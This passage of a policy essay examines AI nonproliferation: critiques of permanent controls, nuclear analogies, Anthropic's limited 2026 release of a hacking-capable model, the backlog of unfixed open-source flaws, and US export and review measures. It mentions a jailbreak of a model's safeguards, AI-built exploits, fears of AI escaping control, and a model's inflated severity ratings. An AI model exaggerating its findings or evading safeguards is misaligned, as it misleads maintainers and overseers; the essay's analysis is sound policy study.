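She probably overestimated how long buffers last. She wrote that a capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip at home within only a couple of years. But attackers can rent larger machines, so the lag before an open release matters more. By late 2026 that lag was about three months for general ability and six or seven months for hacking. Few governments can rebuild the security of a national power grid in that time. A buffer this short can work only if forecasts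 come much earlier or preparations start before anyone knows which capability is coming.

### What Toner concedes

Her argument applies only to misuse. She finds several of the paper's measures promising for frontier targets. Export controls can reduce the number of groups able to build the largest clusters, and firmware that reports a chip's location might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. She is also much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long dealt with the misuse of dangerous tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

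The distinction between the two kinds of target has become less clear since she wrote. She described frontier systems as the largest and most compute-intensive, but some of the most capable models of 2026 fell below California's compute threshold, so regulators cannot identify frontier systems by the size of their training runs alone.

Toner also admits that adaptation might fail. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and conflict between great powers. Even a single threat could cause huge damage if defences against it proved too hard to build. A new technique might also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

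### Whether a delay would be enough

Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when she questions them, to want something more modest. They expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions would need to last only a short time. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. She largely agrees with these measures, but objects that their supporters publicly defend them as a permanent barrier against terrorists, when many of them worry at least as much about AI escaping human control. By contrast, she reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as calling for an indefinite policy.

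The case for a temporary policy fits the cost calculation fairly well. After two years, a capability that first cost $100 million would still cost nearly $3 million at the central rate, plus the salaries of people able to do the work. Most violent groups could not afford that, and the government would not yet have to inspect every server room. Toner's warning about invasive enforcement applies mainly to later years, after a temporary policy would have ended.

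But a temporary policy makes sense only if there is reason to think the world will be safer when it ends. Its supporters expect that by then AI will have helped build strong defences, or that governments will have worked out how to manage the technology. Fast progress makes both more likely, but it also shortens the delay. If AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic research, so that costs fell sixfold every six months, they would fall from $100 million to $1 million in under 16 months instead of 31. Leading companies could keep the new methods secret for a while, but hiring, leaks and independent discovery would gradually spread them.

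### Whether the best models can protect against older ones

If defenders always have better AI than attackers, a fixed capability might stop being dangerous as the best models improve. Pilz and colleagues laid the basis for this idea in 2023. They describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance. Both effects help small companies, but they also help the company with the largest budget, which can stay ahead even as its old capabilities spread. It could use its newest model to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models found them.

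The leading developer's advantage shrinks where extra ability stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one now adds almost no practical value, and anyone can match the leader. If hacking or virus design has a similar ceiling, attackers will eventually catch up. The leader could still run many more copies of its model, which helps with work such as scanning code.

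Some tasks favour the attacker even when the defender has a better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that cannot easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Vaccines and drugs also take months to test and manufacture, however quickly a model designs them. The ability of good AI to beat bad AI therefore differs between computer security and biology, and a policy that relies on it in one field may be reckless in the other.

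Better AI finds software flaws, but people still have to install the fixes. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI's staff built with GLM-5.3 relied on the delay in installing them. A better defensive model would not have prevented those attacks unless it also got the updates onto people's computers sooner. Defenders may also need legal permission, since an AI system that guards a hospital has to read the hospital's network traffic and may have to act without waiting for a person. Toner accepts that frontier models can help in some cases, but she treats them as one way of using the buffer, not as a reason to pursue nonproliferation overall.

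### Whether a few powerful states could hold the line

Supporters of long-term control also point out that governments have cooperated on this kind of problem before, even with their enemies. The United States and China are rivals, but neither would gain from terrorists being able to make a pandemic. Most of the leading AI companies are in these two countries, and America and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips. If both governments stopped their companies from publishing dangerous model weights and put pressure on everyone else, there would be far fewer possible leaks.

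The Cold War offers some support. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly cooperated in the 1960s to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, and each restrained its own allies.

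An agreement between Washington and Beijing would address Chinese open-weight models, which American policy can't do alone. It would do less about falling costs. Once a hundred chips can train a dangerous model, the two governments would have to police small data centres in every country, including those that never agreed to this. They would also keep the capabilities they denied to others. Toner calls strict nonproliferation "freedom-damaging" because enforcement would have to become increasingly invasive. She also notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. A cartel of two states would have the means and an excuse to carry it out.

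### How well the nuclear comparison holds

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI and nuclear technology differ too much for one to guide policy on the other. AI has uses across the whole economy, so limiting it does far more economic harm than limiting enriched uranium. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. Most importantly, they find no ingredient of AI that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, China is learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. In their view, export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

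Their point about gradual value is weaker against the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* than against nuclear comparisons in general. A model's value to a country's economy or army rises gradually as the model improves. But a terrorist who needs help making a virus either gets enough help from a model or does not, which is much closer to having a bomb or not having one.

Robichaud draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected the cost of acquiring them to fall by a factor of two to five. Yet only nine countries have them today. Robichaud concludes that powerful technology does not always spread, and that weak early rules can grow stronger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had little effective verification at first, and governments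 tightened it after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

That history is less comforting because AI is moving faster. McNamara was looking about ten years ahead, while at the central rate for AI, costs fall fivefold in 11 months. Governments needed three decades to build a strong nuclear regime, which would be far too long for AI.

Toner's comparison also needs a correction, because enriching uranium has become much easier. She writes that nuclear technology has not become easier in the way AI has, which is true of the amount of uranium in a bomb. But Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, found evidence that even developing countries already had the technical ability to build gas centrifuges, the machines that separate out the uranium a bomb needs. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired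 centrifuges with very modest resources. Enrichment once used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By 2014, according to Kemp, as quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million.

Nuclear technology got cheaper, but the bomb did not spread widely. Kemp infers that controls on technology are no longer enough, particularly because a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect, and that policy should address why states want the bomb. Robichaud similarly argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb because allies promised to protect them, they feared sanctions or air strikes, and a strong taboo grew up around the weapon.

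This partly supports Toner, since it suggests that controls on supply fail as technology improves. But it also shows that a technology can get cheaper without spreading if the people who could acquire it have good reasons not to. Those reasons restrain governments. A terrorist group has no territory to defend or trade to lose, and may want the destruction that the taboo condemns. Nuclear security against such groups depends mainly on locking up the material, and Toner argues that AI's nearest equivalent, a large stock of chips, becomes less necessary each year.

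The physical requirements for a biological weapon do not shrink in the same way. Someone with perfect instructions still needs DNA, equipment and a place to work, so Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders. Governments may find nuclear-style controls easier to apply to those supplies than to the model that wrote the instructions.

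## Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not offer the model to the public because Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave the model to selected technology firms and maintainers of important software so that they could repair their products before other developers had a similar model. No law required Anthropic to restrict the release. Its approach was close to Toner's recommendation a year earlier to use the adaptation buffer to strengthen defences.

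### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the programme's eleven launch partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, which they could use to scan their own products and open-source software.

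Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $2.5 million to open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days. It hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

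### What the model could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

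An attacker also has to exploit a flaw, by building something that uses it to crash or take control of a program. Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source code and graded the results on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control. Pluralsight's *What is Claude Mythos?* quotes the results as 595 crashes at the lowest two levels, a handful at the next two, and complete control of ten fully updated targets. DataNorth AI's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to trigger known flaws from a description, compared with 66.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

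Those are the company's own results, but government testers also found a large improvement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

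The networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The researchers were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searching at the time, and older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

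### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Before a flaw stops being useful to attackers, someone has to reproduce what the model found and judge how serious it is. The software's maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it. The head start helps with a flaw only if all of this happens before attackers have a comparable model.

In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. Even when everybody acts promptly, fixing a flaw and publishing its details therefore takes about two months, not counting any wait before someone checks the flaw.

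Companies that control their own software fixed flaws quickly. According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The report gave no total for the flaws that partners had fixed.

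The record for open-source software is more complete and much less encouraging. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself and published running totals. Openwall (2026), an open-source security group, recorded the reports and fixes as of May. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives later figures, which include flaws found by its other models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
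|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they fixed about three a day. Reports without a known fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms, and because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But the dashboard counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases the repair, even if no one has installed it.

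In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs. That explanation has become less convincing. Even if all 629 fixes had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

Anthropic also said that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and this explanation fits the evidence better. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By contrast, businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a publicly available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they were repairing their own code and had staff to do it. Aspen Digital's review of the months after the announcement also found that faster discovery had not led to faster repair.

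The reports also overstated how serious many of the flaws were. Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Exaggerated ratings do harm because overworked volunteers rely on them to decide what to fix first. Maintainers had also fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic told them about them.

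### How long the lead lasted

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert tasks, at 71.4 per cent against 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

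These comparisons made the two models look closer than they were. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and that many of the benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. On harder tests of building exploits, the partners' version was well ahead of GPT-5.5. Within a month, OpenAI had nearly matched the early version, but not the one that defenders were using.

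By late July, the 32-step attack no longer distinguished Mythos Preview from its competitors. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI planned to publish by 27 July, completed it in 1 of 10. Kimi K3 was much weaker than the strongest models at building exploits. It gained full control in none of 41 tasks, whereas they did so in 20 on average.

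Open models came closer to Mythos Preview in the autumn. In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, which matches the frontier of mid-March to mid-April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the middle of that period, so the estimate does not show whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with it.

Defenders had less than a month before a competitor had a roughly similar model, a little under four months before an open model could sometimes finish the same simulated attack, and about half a year before an open model came near Mythos Preview's level. Some partners had also started several weeks before the announcement. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that a few weeks may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. They consider this an unusually easy case, since a company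 can repair its own code quickly but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. Judging by the open-source figures, even in computer security a few weeks were probably enough only for well-staffed organisations.

Nobody has shown how many attacks the head start prevented. GPT-5.5 came out without causing a disaster, which might mean that the early repairs worked, that the model's safeguards worked, or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

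### Whether weaker models could have done the same work

Within two days of the announcement, critics could cite an experiment by Stanislav Fort's company AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws. His team showed eight small or cheap models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight spotted the problem, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Most of the models failed on the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, though one small open model worked out the whole problem. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

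The test left out the hardest part of the search. Fort's team had already picked out the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to find it among thousands of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and adds that the small models received hints about what to look for. Fort had acknowledged that his experiment did not test a complete search.

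In a follow-up, his team gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model recognised the code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 100 are flawed, and a model catches every flaw but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound functions. It would raise 4,995 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of its warnings would be real. Good software around the model can filter out many of these false alarms, and AISLE sells such software. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort cites a scoreboard from the University of California, Berkeley, that ranks his company first in three of eight categories, ahead of Anthropic and Google.

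The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a more realistic test. They had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview scanned it. One of its five findings was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

The critics were largely right about finding flaws. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of them. But the critics were wrong where they extended the argument to exploits. The benchmarks show a clear jump there, and Fort's small models did not reproduce the most inventive step in Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD. The difference matters to the decision to withhold the model because attackers need exploits, while defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws.

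### Whether the warning was marketing

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he described the company's attitude as "trust us".

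Anthropic gained from the attention its warning drew, and its evidence was hard to check in April, when only its own staff and invited organisations could use the model. But AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, confirmed that the model could carry out attacks.

The complaint about secrecy was stronger. Anthropic could hardly publish the details of unrepaired flaws, so it published a code computed from the details of each one. Outsiders can use the code to check that the company has not altered its account, but only once the details are published. The records have also been inconsistent. When Garrity checked them, the dashboard listed 421 flaws as fixed and the itemised list only 202. Schneier's point about repairs also proved accurate, although the main cause seems to have been maintainers' lack of time rather than dishonest figures.

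### Who chose, and who was left out

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations would get early protection. Most of those it named were large American businesses that already had strong security teams. Anthropic justified the choice by saying that billions of people use their software. This is a good argument for protecting those users, since someone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's access to the model without needing their own. But it doesn't help a water company that runs specialised control software from a supplier outside the programme. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, warned that the makers of such software, and open-source developers, might lack either access to these models or the resources to act on what the models found.

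Anthropic widened access in stages. The programme added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The White House reportedly delayed one expansion, citing a shortage of computing power, and in June an export order suspended all access for a few weeks. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. It had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run work of this kind, but in October it was still setting the terms of access itself.

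Later events give the most support to the complaint about small organisations, and the original budget helps explain why. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million in donations to open-source groups, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the results. In August, it announced a further $35 million for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This was more than four months after the launch and almost four weeks after Moonshot's date for publishing Kimi K3.

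## US government control of model releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June the US government had made the company switch off two newer models and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. No statute gave officials the power to approve AI models before release. They relied on a voluntary testing scheme, which President Trump had ordered at the start of June, and on export controls, which no administration had previously enforced against the use of a model.

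### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony for a previous draft at a few hours' notice, according to The Washington Times (2026). The White House's final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with computer security. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models qualify.

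This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of California's compute threshold. But because the test is classified, a developer can't run it and has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. The secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats every company alike. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

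A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sending it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to show major new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology before release. The order added the NSA's test and gave officials a say in which partners get early access.

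Reviewing a closed model before release can use up time that defenders need. Open-weight models are about six months behind closed models in hacking. If the developer of an open model works independently, a 30-day review cuts defenders' head start to about five months, unless officials use those 30 days to start repairs. A developer that relies on distillation can't begin copying the closed model until it has customers, so the review delays the copy too.

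The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned of gaps if a major developer declined to join, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if reviews were too short to find the risks. Details of unreleased models stored on government computers could also attract hackers. The agencies that judge the models also want to use them. Three days after the order, Trump told national security officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

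The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer does not rule out blocking a model under other powers, and another section preserves whatever authority agencies have under existing laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used that kind of authority.

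### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5, its new model for general use, or Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees but exempted permanent residents. Officials cited a way around Fable's safeguards as the reason.

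Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off worldwide and left its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

Partial access returned on 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's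 *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The suspension lasted 18 days.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office behind the Diffusion Rule, uses such letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The licence requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

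The department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for that concern, but the firm knew of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

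Both powers concern exports, and it is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might treat as the export.

| Possible export | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
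| Individual answers | Users who get information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks | The letter named the two models, not particular answers or items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export |

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework and saw some promise in the theory that dangerous answers are controlled technology. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's wording counts against that theory, because Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

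The department therefore had to rely mostly on the claim that access is an export. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that BIS has normally used "release" to mean handing over the technology itself, such as a program's source code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which put remote use of software outside export controls, were still on its website in June. In January the House also passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

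Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign company copy some of a model's ability through ordinary access, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run. Regulators excluded object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. This argument is persuasive as a reading of the regulation but less reassuring about the danger, because distillation is a practical way to build a competitive model.

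The essay also suggests that Anthropic could defend itself by arguing that export rules exempt software a company has distributed widely. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the software.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, leaving the court little time to rule. Mayer Brown warns that if answering a prompt is an export, any company that offers AI products over the internet to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain them, might need licences.

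### The government's case and the objections

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, gave a public account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein relates. Sacks said that a company both sides trusted had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The company was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a ban.

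The argument for acting fast was reasonable, since cutting off access helps most before attackers have learned to use the weakness. A government can also reverse a suspension that proves unnecessary, and the US government reversed this one within three weeks.

Anthropic argued, in effect, that the marginal risk was small, because the reported bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If that was right, the order prevented very little, since an attacker could have switched to GPT-5.5. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's statement contained test results that an outsider could check. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government and Anthropic made the models more secure before they returned. This suggests that their security could be improved, although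 Anthropic also had a commercial reason to agree to changes that would get its products back on sale.

Anthropic also complained that officials had no clear standard. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of what the safeguards block. But Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent narrower jailbreaks, and argued that recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same rule to every developer. This is a fair objection to requiring perfect safeguards, but officials could still set a standard based on how much a jailbreak unlocks, how easily, and whether other models already offer the same help. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish technical criteria for the models that worried it,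 so that all developers would know the limit.

The order also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from organisations that used it to find and repair software flaws. Only ten days before the letter, Trump had told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to models of this kind. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could even exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's exemption for Anthropic's staff solved that problem for Mythos 5, but only after 14 days.

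Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight without a public explanation. The requirement made no exception for allies and, read literally, applied to Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable. Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Lost trust could also undermine nonproliferation. A foreign bank or ministry that fears another shutdown has good reason to run an open-weight model, the best of which are Chinese, on its own computers, where no government can switch it off remotely. The 18-day interruption was probably too short to change many such decisions, but customers would find a second one harder to dismiss as an accident.

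Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting in court since February to label the company a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This seems to support their suspicion, particularly if GPT-5.5 really could do the same things. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, so Anthropic was not their only concern. OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a compulsory order, which according to Sacks came after it had refused a request.

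Anthropic's statement supported giving the government the ability to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay earlier that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed that the government be able to stop a model that independent assessors judged unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under such a system, outside experts would have examined the problem with Fable before officials acted. That would have been fairer but slower, so a law of this kind would need a temporary emergency power for cases in which a few days matter.

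### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone. Instead, on 26 June, with Fable 5 still unavailable, it launched the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July the administration approved a wider launch, which took place the next day.

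The restriction lasted 13 days. That may have been enough for officials to test the safeguards, but it gave defenders very little time. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, so an organisation that found one with GPT-5.6 on the first day would probably still have been fixing it when the public got the model.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, doubts that OpenAI's consent was voluntary. The doubt is plausible, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic after it refused a similar request, and the order against Anthropic was still partly in force. Altman also clearly would have preferred an open launch. But there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company had prepared a restricted release of its own in April, before the executive order. OpenAI described the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as a temporary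 step while it and the administration worked out a repeatable process for future models.

Google followed the same practice in July, when it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### The unpublished August framework

The repeatable process was supposed to be the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. The administration did not tell the public which models the framework covered, what the threshold was or who the trusted partners were. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still secret more than two months later. He also asks whether companies that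 join may still share their models with foreign governments.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. No single step amounts to a licence, he argues, but officials now set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early and decide when it can be released to the public. Other developers could see from the export order what might happen if they refused. Conner worries less about government control itself than about a president exercising it alone and in secret. Officials could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He presents both abuses as hypothetical, and nobody has reported that either has happened.

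Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected in remarks that Forlini quotes to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. His complaint that the rules are voluntary and Conner's that they are compulsory can both be right, but about different companies. Officials can press a large American developer that sells to the government, depends on foreign customers and can't withstand a sudden suspension. They have much less leverage over a company with none of these ties, and the framework places no legal duty on it.

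The secrecy also favours companies that have seen the rules, because they can schedule a launch around the review and tell customers when to expect a model. A smaller developer can't know whether its next model will qualify until it asks. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the administration to publish the text. Officials could probably satisfy much of this demand by publishing the timetable, the criteria for choosing partners and a way to appeal, while keeping only the classified test questions secret.

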